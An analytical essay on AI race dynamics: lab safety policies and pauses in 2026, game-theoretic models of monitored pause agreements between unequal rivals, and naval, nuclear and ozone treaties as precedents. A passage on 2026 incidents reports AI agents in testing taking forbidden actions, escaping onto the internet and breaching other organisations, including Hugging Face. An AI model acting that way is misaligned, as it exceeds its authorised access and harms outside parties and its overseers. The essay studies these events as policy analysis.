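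Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay a highly capable model in two situations. It defines such a model roughly as one that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has one or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

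OpenAI's clause differs in that a rival's release triggers it whether OpenAI is ahead or behind. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

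| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delays until its safety case is strong or its lead is gone | Keeps its usual safeguards |
| All close rivals are careful | Delays until it is at least as careful | Keeps its usual safeguards |
| A close rival is careless | Makes no promise to delay | May lower its safeguards, on conditions |

The last row matters most, because a clear lead is rare when the top position changes every seven weeks. Anthropic's appendix also does not define a significant lead in months, so outsiders could not tell when the promise to delay had ended. Anthropic argues that pausing while others continue could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. This is close to the reasoning behind the "Savior's Trap" and depends just as much on judging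 rivals accurately.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk restricts a leader more than a laggard. If the rival's system is much weaker than OpenAI's, weakening OpenAI's safeguards would add risk by giving attackers new abilities. If the two systems are equally capable, attackers could use the rival's instead. As their leads shrink, OpenAI has more room to lower its safeguards and Anthropic's promise to delay lapses. Both policies are consistent with the one-shot models, in which a leader takes fewer precautions when the laggard is close.

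The clause limits how far a race could lower safety. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI was at 80 when a careless rival released an equally dangerous system at 20. OpenAI could lower its score to 21 but no further. A similar clause would not let the rival go below 20, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. Two developers that both followed such a rule could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, but one careless developer could lead several careful ones to weaken theirs.

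The index's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index is a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

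Anthropic's intentions may have changed less than the text of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who takes significant responsibility for the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The post acknowledges that Anthropic let people believe the promise to pause was firmer than it was. A policy of this kind sets only a minimum, and in April Anthropic added a sentence making clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

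### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release without tight limits because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. In June it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model on national security grounds. According to the Future of Life Institute, similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. A government is most likely to intervene against the most capable system, so leading developers face some delays because of their position, whether or not they would have chosen to wait.

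In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training after one of its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's unreleased Astra model was also close to the "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release. Under that framework, one would expect a pause to strengthen the safeguards regardless of how close rivals were.

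Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs. Gan's simulated developers use 5 percent of their computing power for safety when they race. The two figures may not cover the same workloads, but the monitoring is expensive for a company in a close race, and unlike the pause, it is a continuing cost.

OpenAI announced further safety measures in the autumn. On 29 October it revised its guidelines for how models should behave, while admitting that its current models do not fully follow them, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists, under 9 November, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections from training to public release. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, stops the work automatically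 if a model gets online, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI also kept releasing products in these months, including GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, on 5 November.

Anthropic paused some training in 2026 after its models took unauthorised actions. In October it promised to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

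Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) described new restrictions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company has paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called such delays costly and said that no safety problem had caused the six-week postponement.

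Anthropic is using its slowdown in developing new models partly to reassign staff. It has already moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and research on making models behave as intended, and will move more than 100 others, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. If Gan's simulations are a guide, how Anthropic uses the slowdown matters as much as how many weeks it lasts.

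A critic could answer that the pauses are small parts of a race that Anthropic helps drive. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger accepts that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but argues that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, it encourages others to race too. Measuring that effect would require knowing how fast rivals would have moved without Anthropic.

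### Why incidents and pauses came from the same companies

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened at leading companies, so being ahead does not guarantee caution. Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported tests in which a model did things its developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to Tahiti Infos. Some models got onto the internet and broke into other organisations' sites, though without major consequences so far.

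These four companies, counting Google DeepMind as part of Google, also have the four highest scores in the safety index. More capable models can do more damage when something goes wrong, and running many tests with autonomous agents creates more chances for that to happen. But these companies may also report their incidents more fully. A trailing company that neither monitors its agents closely nor publishes what it finds would appear to have no incidents.

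The pauses have the same problem. OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's earlier one followed incidents, so they may show only that companies respond to known failures. Companies also have selfish reasons to respond, because another breach could bring lawsuits, lost customers or government orders. The two companies slowed down within a few months of each other, so each lost less ground than it would have by pausing alone.

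Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because Amodei denies that an incident caused it. But it came 11 days after Anthropic's stock-market debut, when the company was worth more than $1 trillion and could afford a costly delay. Its wealth may therefore explain the delay as well as its position in the race. In January, Anthropic will decide whether to extend the delay. If a rival has released a much stronger model by then, an extension would show that the company can hold back even when it is falling behind.

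## Models of agreements between unequal rivals

Anthropic can end its delay at any time, and a rival that kept going could make the delay pointless. An agreement would let rivals slow down together, but it works only if each side prefers joining to what would happen without an agreement and, after joining, prefers complying to cheating in secret. A gap between the rivals can make either condition easier or harder to meet.

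### What each side gains by joining

In Gan's simulation, a 12-month joint pause for safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, hardly better than the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. The laggard would overtake a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months, but a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends when one country completes the takeoff. If both must complete it, the 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79 percent.

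The terms also determine who gains. An agreement can freeze both sides where they are, which preserves the leader's rank, or let the laggard catch up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is the strength of the rivalry. Suppose the leader has 100 units of capability, the laggard has 70 and ψ is 0.5. A freeze gives the leader a security of 65 and the laggard 20. If the laggard catches up, both get 50, so the laggard gains 30 and the leader loses 15. The laggard could then compensate the leader with something else of value and still come out ahead. If ψ is 1 or more, the leader loses at least as much as the laggard gains, and no compensation would satisfy both.

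The formula leaves out the risk of disaster, which is the main reason to stop. But it shows why a laggard may resent a freeze even when the freeze makes both sides safer. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that the United States has long pushed for arms control treaties that lock in its own advantages. A laggard that expects a treaty to do this will ask what it gets in return for staying behind.

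### Four outcomes of a choice between racing and pausing

Whether a country joins an agreement also depends on what its rival would do without one. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. As in the earlier one-shot models, safety reduces a state's chance of winning. A state that pauses has full safety, while a state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so it has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster if it wins. A safe victory is worth 1, and each state loses C in a disaster, where C can be greater than 1.

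The table gives the values of C that lead to each outcome when enmity is 1 and decisiveness is 10, calculated from the paper's formulas. The outcome names are the paper's.

| Gap | Both race (Preemption) | Both race or both pause (Trust) | Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
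| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

In the Trust range, each state wants to pause if the other does and to race if the other does, so a credible promise to pause is enough. In the Preemption range, both would be better off pausing together, but the laggard would race whatever the leader did, so the leader would race too. If the states are level, each would race whatever the other did. In the last two cases, they would need a way to detect and respond to cheating.

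Roussel and colleagues say that a joint race is most likely when the states are nearly level. But in this example, the cost of disaster needed to rule out a forced race rises from 1.6 when the states are level to about 3.1 when the gap is 0.13. A state slightly behind has more to gain from racing than one that is level, and the leader isn't yet far enough ahead to pause whatever its rival does.

Less decisive races favour pausing. At a decisiveness of 5, states that are level in the race can sustain a joint pause when C is above 0.8, and they always pause when C is above 2.2. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared, accumulating risks to a race game could create conditions for cooperation.

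No measurement of C exists. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a disaster, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how much strategic advantage a government would give up to avoid the risk.

### When the leader would pause and the laggard would race

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and C is 2, which is in the Subversion range. The formulas give these expected payoffs:

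| | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Laggard's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.45 | −0.20 | 12% | 15% |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | 0.51 | 0.21 | 38% | 6% |
| Both pause | 0.88 | 0.12 | 12% | 0% |

The leader does better to pause even though the laggard is racing, because it is still the favourite and avoids most of the danger. The laggard knows this, so it would refuse to join an agreement to pause, since it gets 0.21 if it races against a paused leader and only 0.12 if it pauses too. The leader's promise to pause gives the laggard no reason to join, because the leader would pause anyway.

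The leader could threaten to race unless the laggard joined a pause, but carrying out the threat would lower the leader's own payoff from 0.51 to 0.45. It would do better to pay the laggard to join. By racing, the laggard raises its own payoff by 0.09 and lowers the leader's by 0.37, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off with a joint pause.

Even a very distant laggard races if C is below about 4.2. Racing multiplies its small chance of winning by about 4.5 and endangers the world only if it wins. At a gap of 0.5, it wins 3 percent of the time and the chance of disaster is 0.4 percent. A leader could safely ignore such a laggard in this model, but not if the laggard's system could cause a disaster even after the laggard lost. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a loser might keep developing its system.

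### The monitoring game

In the Roussel model, neither state can respond to the other's choice. Gan adds monitoring and a chance to respond. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the laggard accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and then each chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. These are the payoffs before the cost of monitoring:

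| | Laggard pauses | Laggard advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, laggard 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, laggard 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Gan values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, which the two countries share equally unless one of them breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation, in which both pause, is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. Gan chose these values for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control.

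If monitors detect a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the other country would get only 0.6 by waiting. The response window, w, is the number of months in which a restart still helps. If monitors detect an advance at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they fail to detect it within the window is e^(−m × w).

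A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the monitors miss it and 1.0 if they catch it in time. The chance that they miss it is e^(−m × w), so the expected payoff from cheating is 1 + 2.2 × e^(−m × w). A country that complies gets 2.5. The countries therefore comply if the chance of escaping detection is at most 1.5 / 2.2, or 68 percent, which requires m × w to be at least 0.383. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating because, compared with complying, a country loses 1.5 if it is caught and gains only 0.7 if it isn't.

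Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. Joining is worthwhile only if 2.5 − 27 × m is at least 1.0, which limits m to 0.0556, or one detection every 18 months on average. The agreement can pass both tests only if the window w is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. A shorter window would require more monitoring than the agreement is worth to the countries.

Passing both tests does not guarantee cooperation, because both countries still race if each expects the other to advance. A government may also want more than a 32 percent chance of detecting cheating in time. Even a 50 percent chance within a 12-month window would require m to be 0.058, slightly more than the countries would pay for.

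### Why the agreement runs out of time

At the start of the pause, the laggard needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, so the leader has a 12-month window. Both countries then stop improving their AI, so the capability gap stays the same. But they keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts in month 18 has eight times as much computing power as one that starts immediately, so it closes the gap in less time.

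| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of the monitoring needed | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, the monitoring needed reduces each country's payoff by more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so racing, with a payoff of 1.0, is better. An observer who looked only at the two countries' best models would see no change.

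Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. The limit falls to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. Gan compares these dates with Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a US–Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040. On the baseline numbers, support for a five-year pause would run out in its second year, unless monitoring became much cheaper or the gain from cooperating grew.

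The result depends on treating a temporary lead as a strategic victory. In Gan's simulation, a laggard that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still completes the takeoff first. If only finishing first matters, the laggard gains nothing by cheating. The game applies if a country could use a few months' lead, for example to disable its rival's programme.

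Greater danger doesn't always make the agreement stronger. When Gan uses the simulation's own risks, which are 80 percent for a race and 2.3 percent for a 36-month joint pause, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart and cause a race. A laggard that knew this could cheat without fear of a response. After about six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough that the leader's threat to restart becomes credible, and the countries can support the agreement from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent risk instead, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that support ends almost immediately.

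### Rivals that are more alike

Gan varies one kind of inequality at a time. The last column of the table shows how long the countries can support the agreement.

| Change | Window at the start | Window needed | Last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.0 months | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Laggard gets 59% of its initial progress from its own research, instead of 19% | 7.6 months | 6.9 months | 2.5 |
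| Laggard has the leader's computing power but is still six months behind | 4.4 months | 6.9 months | Never |
| Equal rivals, where a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 months | 6.9 months | Never |
| Equal rivals, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | 6.9 months | 12.4 |
| Leader would have 55% of control after a race | 12.0 months | 8.9 months | 10.8 |
| Leader would have 60% of control after a race | 12.0 months | 11.2 months | 2.9 |

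A laggard with more computing power can close the gap faster because it relies less on diffusion from the leader, which weakens as the gap narrows. If two rivals are level, one that cheats on an agreement moves ahead immediately. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating, so an agreement between equals works only if a cheater would need a long lead to win.

Cheaper monitoring matters most between rivals that are nearly equal. At half the baseline monitoring cost, the window needed is 3.4 months, and an agreement becomes possible even with a laggard that has as much computing power as the leader.

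In the last two rows, a laggard that expects only 40 percent of control gets 2.14 from cooperating and 0.76 from racing, so joining gains it 1.38 rather than 1.5. Successful cheating would still bring it 3.2. The laggard will therefore accept less monitoring, although deterring it takes more. Under Gan's formulas, the agreement can't start if the leader would have more than about 62 percent of control.

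### Whether a wide gap helps or hurts

The models appear to differ on whether parity makes an agreement easier to sustain. In the Roussel example, evenly matched rivals can sustain a joint pause at a disaster cost of 1.6, while rivals with a gap of 0.2 need a disaster cost of 3.6. In Gan's game, evenly matched rivals may have no time to respond to cheating.

The results differ because a gap has two effects. It gives the leader time to respond, since the laggard must close the gap before it benefits from cheating. It also lowers what the laggard can expect from a freeze, which makes racing or cheating more attractive. The Roussel model leaves out the time to respond. Gan includes both effects but varies them separately, and notes that they would work in opposite directions if a wider lead also gave the leader more control after a race.

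A gap therefore helps an agreement only if it lengthens the response window more than it lengthens the window needed. This suggests separating the two effects by keeping the capability gap but giving the laggard a larger share of the benefits.

### Paying the laggard to stay behind

Suppose the leader would have 60 percent of control after a race, but promises the laggard an equal share if both comply until the end. This transfers 0.36 of expected payoff from the leader to the laggard. Under Gan's formulas, the minimum window then falls from 11.2 months to about 7.2, so the agreement lasts until about month 17 instead of month 2.9. If the leader promised the laggard more than about 53 percent, the leader itself would be too tempted to cheat.

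The reward works because the laggard loses it if monitors catch it cheating. If the leader instead pays more of the monitoring bill, so that the countries together can spend all their gains from the agreement on monitoring, the window needed falls only to 10.3 months, and the agreement ends at about month 6. Paying less for monitoring makes the laggard more willing to join but gives it no extra reason to comply.

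A promise to share control, like the pledge to donate extreme profits described earlier, is hard to enforce once one country has won. A leader can make a more credible offer by sharing benefits in stages during the pause, for example by giving the laggard access to its models for medicine or industry. The leader can then withhold further benefits if the laggard cheats, and the laggard can leave the agreement if the benefits stop.

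Any reward also has an upper limit. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a state would be better off without a deal if it had to offer more than the deal saves it. The leader in the Subversion example can therefore offer up to 0.37 for a joint pause. But a laggard that learns it will be rewarded for stopping has a reason to start racing, or to appear to.

### Sharing safety research

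Gan considers an agreement that commits the laggard to do as much safety research as the leader. In the simulation, this cuts the risk during a 36-month joint pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. If the same proportional cut applies to the game's 10 percent risk, cooperation is worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, the window needed falls to 5.4 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The agreement still lasts longer than it would without this commitment as long as checking the safety work does not raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

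Gan assumes that the laggard loses the benefit of shared safety research if it cheats or leaves, but a country would keep the safety techniques it had already learned. If the shared research also cut the risks of racing and cheating by a third, Gan's formulas would give a required window of 12.6 months, and the agreement could not start. Both cooperation and racing would be safer, so the countries would have less to gain by avoiding a race.

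Shared research could still be worthwhile because it lowers the risk if the agreement fails. A leader that also wants to support the agreement could offer help the laggard needs continually, such as model testing or computing power for safety work.

### Setting unequal limits

Instead of paying a laggard, the parties could let it keep developing until it is closer to the leader. This shortens the time the leader has to respond. In the simplified example from the section on simulations, where a 100-unit gap gives a catch-up time of 12 months, the leader could let the laggard close about 62 units before the catch-up time fell to 6.89 months. In practice, growing computing power would reduce the amount the laggard could be allowed to close.

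The parties could also limit the laggard's chips more tightly than the leader's, which could allow an agreement to start with a smaller gap in capability. Gan calculates that, for an agreement to start, a laggard that learns nothing from the leader must be at least 11.6 months behind if it has as much computing power as the leader, 7.3 months if it has half as much, and 4.9 months if it has a quarter. The laggard might refuse a tighter limit, because having fewer chips would put it at a disadvantage when the pause ended.

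A freeze on both countries' chips would avoid that difficulty, since the window in Gan's game shrinks only because computing power grows. But neither country could then expand its AI services for customers, and inspectors would have to verify how many chips each country had as well as how it used them.

### When inspection threatens security

Gan treats monitoring as a financial cost. Coe and Vaynman argue that this cost is usually trivial next to that of an arms race, and that the main difficulty is how much inspectors learn. In their model, one state could arm secretly and the other could inspect it. The inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much military information that the inspecting state would rather attack or start an arms race than keep the deal.

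Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lasting deal is worth 100 to two states together. The inspected state could expect 35 from expelling the inspectors and arming, and the other could expect 55 from a conflict. These add up to 90, so the deal can give each state more than it would get by abandoning it. If the inspections reveal targets that let the second state expect 70 from a conflict, the two would need 105 to stay in the deal, and no division of 100 is enough. Coe and Vaynman find that when inspections don't improve the second state's prospects in a conflict, some level of inspection always makes a deal possible, however tempting it is to cheat. They also show in an online appendix that their main results hold when both states can arm.

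Their evidence includes Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. Records of Iraqi meetings show that officials worried about giving inspectors this access. American officials largely took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The case shows that a state may refuse inspection even when it has nothing to hide about its weapons, but not that Iraq would have accepted a deal if the inspections had been harmless.

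A laggard may have more to fear from inspection because it has more weaknesses to hide. According to War on the Rocks, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed mutual aerial inspection, known as Open Skies, when Soviet security depended on hiding how weak the country was. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, considers monitoring harder to combine with security when a state's forces are relatively small. A laggard with only a few large data centres could likewise fear that inspectors would show its rival where to strike. The leader worries instead that inspectors could take its methods home, which would speed up diffusion and shorten the window that the inspections are supposed to protect.

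AI is also difficult to inspect because the same chips and models have civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states that want to limit a military technology without giving up its civilian benefits. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but argues that a race to superintelligence would be unusually dangerous even for the winner, since it could lead to war between great powers or a loss of control. States might then accept more exposure to inspection than they would for ordinary weapons.

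Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral inspector that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, which could be hard given that the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspections in Iraq. Satellites and other ways of watching from outside don't require a trusted inspector, but they can't easily show what a data centre is computing.

Chips that report on their own use might reveal less. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a tamper-resistant processor to AI chips that could prove whether the chips had followed agreed rules. If two blocs distrusted each other, each could build the protective casing for the other's chips. But a country could still secretly make chips without the device, so Aarne and Petrie would also put cameras and foreign staff in participating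 factories. A laggard trying to build its own chip industry may be especially reluctant to let a rival see those factories.

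## Agreements that unequal rivals have made

Rivals of very different strength have accepted common limits before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave weaker navies lower limits, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave states with and without nuclear weapons different duties. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gave poorer countries more time and money to reach the same goal. AI companies and governments have so far agreed to much less, mainly audits and talks, and to nothing that limits the speed of development.

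### Unequal navies

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great cost. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of its aircraft carriers.

| Country | Capital ships | Share of US limit | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
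| United States | 525,000 tons | 100% | 135,000 tons |
| Britain | 525,000 tons | 100% | 135,000 tons |
| Japan | 315,000 tons | 60% | 81,000 tons |
| France | 175,000 tons | 33% | 60,000 tons |
| Italy | 175,000 tons | 33% | 60,000 tons |

The treaty also stopped most construction of capital ships for ten years.

Japan's naval planners had wanted 70 percent of the US limit because they believed a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. A 70 percent limit would have kept the US fleet below that ratio, at 1.43 times Japan's strength, but the 60 percent limit put it above, at 1.67 times. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams during the talks, so the US negotiators knew Japan would settle for 60 percent.

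In return, Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which the United States had wanted it to scrap. More importantly, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications in most of their western Pacific territories, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. A US fleet would therefore have had to fight far from its nearest major base, in Hawaii, which partly made up for Japan's smaller tonnage.

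The treaty did not provide for inspections. Governments had to tell each other when they began building a capital ship and how large it would be, and battleships took years to build, so a secret fleet was hardly possible. The limits on capital ships broadly held. But the navies moved their competition to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, and some cruisers were heavier than it allowed. A limit on one input to AI could likewise shift the race to whatever the limit doesn't cover.

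### Why Japan withdrew

A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the ratios to smaller ships. It allowed Japan as much submarine tonnage as the United States, about 70 percent as much in light cruisers and destroyers, and 60 percent as much in heavy cruisers. The United States agreed to delay building its last heavy cruisers so that Japan would have about 70 percent as much heavy cruiser tonnage in practice until the treaty expired in 1936.

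Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, accepted these terms against the advice of the naval staff. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year. Opponents of the treaties later forced many officers who supported them out of senior naval posts. The Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1933 Japan announced that it would leave the League of Nations. In 1934 it demanded equal limits for the three largest navies, but Britain and the United States refused. That December Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the Washington treaty, and the treaty's limits expired at the end of 1936.

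Japanese resentment at being ranked below Britain and the United States helped the naval treaties' opponents, but Japan had accepted that rank in 1922. Since then, its aims had expanded from defending its own waters to protecting a growing empire in China from American interference, and the fleet the treaties allowed no longer seemed large enough.

By leaving, Japan also removed a limit that had held back the United States more than Japan. The American economy was several times as large as Japan's, and in 1940 Congress authorised a naval expansion of about 70 percent, which Japan could not match. Kato Tomosaburo had accepted the 60 percent ratio as navy minister partly because he thought Japan would lose a building race. The models of agreements described earlier keep each side's aims fixed, so they can't represent a laggard leaving because it has come to want more.

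The notice period gave the other navies time to respond. The United States had already authorised construction up to its treaty limits in March 1934, and began new battleships in 1937. Japan used these years to design the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed, and kept the ship's size secret. An AI developer might need much less than two years to gain a lead after withdrawing from an agreement.

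### Different duties for nuclear states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

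States without nuclear weapons also benefit from each other's promises not to build them. Many have less to fear from the five recognised nuclear powers than from a neighbour that might build a bomb, and the treaty usually binds that neighbour too. In a race between two AI powers, the laggard would get no such benefit, because its only rival is the one that stays ahead.

IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material and compare the results with what states have declared. The faster a state could turn the material into a weapon, the sooner they aim to detect a diversion. For separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, they aim to do so within about a month. Gan's monitoring game rests on the same comparison between the speed of detection and the speed of cheating. But inspectors learned only after the 1991 Gulf War how much of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme they had missed, including work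 at undeclared sites. The IAEA then drew up a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in states that choose to accept it. The five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only voluntarily, and only of civilian sites.

Members extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The treaty helps explain the low number, as do alliances and the cost of a weapons programme. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty have kept their weapons, and in 2017 more than 120 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly out of frustration with slow disarmament.

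The treaty has worked least well with states that were close to having a bomb. India, which tested a device in 1974, objected to a permanent division between two classes of states and never joined. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. South Africa was an exception. It dismantled its six weapons and then joined in 1991. If an AI treaty fixed countries' ranks as they stood on a certain date, any country only a few months behind the leader would probably raise the same objection as India.

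### More time and money for poorer countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 sets limits on CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of the main chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund, financed by richer countries, to cover poorer countries' extra costs. China and India, which had held out for such help, joined in 1991 and 1992. Rich countries had to end almost all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

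Staying out was costly too, because members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the world has stopped using nearly all the chemicals the protocol originally covered.

Countries report their production and consumption each year, and a committee handles those that miss their targets, often by arranging help for them. Scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. The protocol could survive five years of cheating because the cheaters gained no lasting advantage over other countries. In Gan's game, monitors of an AI agreement would have only months to catch cheating.

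For the same reason, giving a laggard extra time to comply is risky in an AI race. Ten more months at full speed might let it overtake the leader, whereas using CFCs for ten more years did not help poor countries overtake rich ones. Extra time therefore works better for rules on testing and reporting than for limits on speed. The fund is easier to copy, since a leader could pay for part of a laggard's safety work without speeding up the laggard's development.

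### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of oversight that each company promises:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
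- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It does not name a common auditor or testing method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on dates with the government on 3 December. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have the board committee review compliance by the January date.

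The accord sets the same duties for every company that signed, including Anthropic and xAI, although Anthropic scores four times as high as xAI in the latest AI Safety Index. It may therefore change safety practices most at the signatories that now do the least. But no Chinese or European company signed, so the accord leaves out most of the low-scoring developers in that index.

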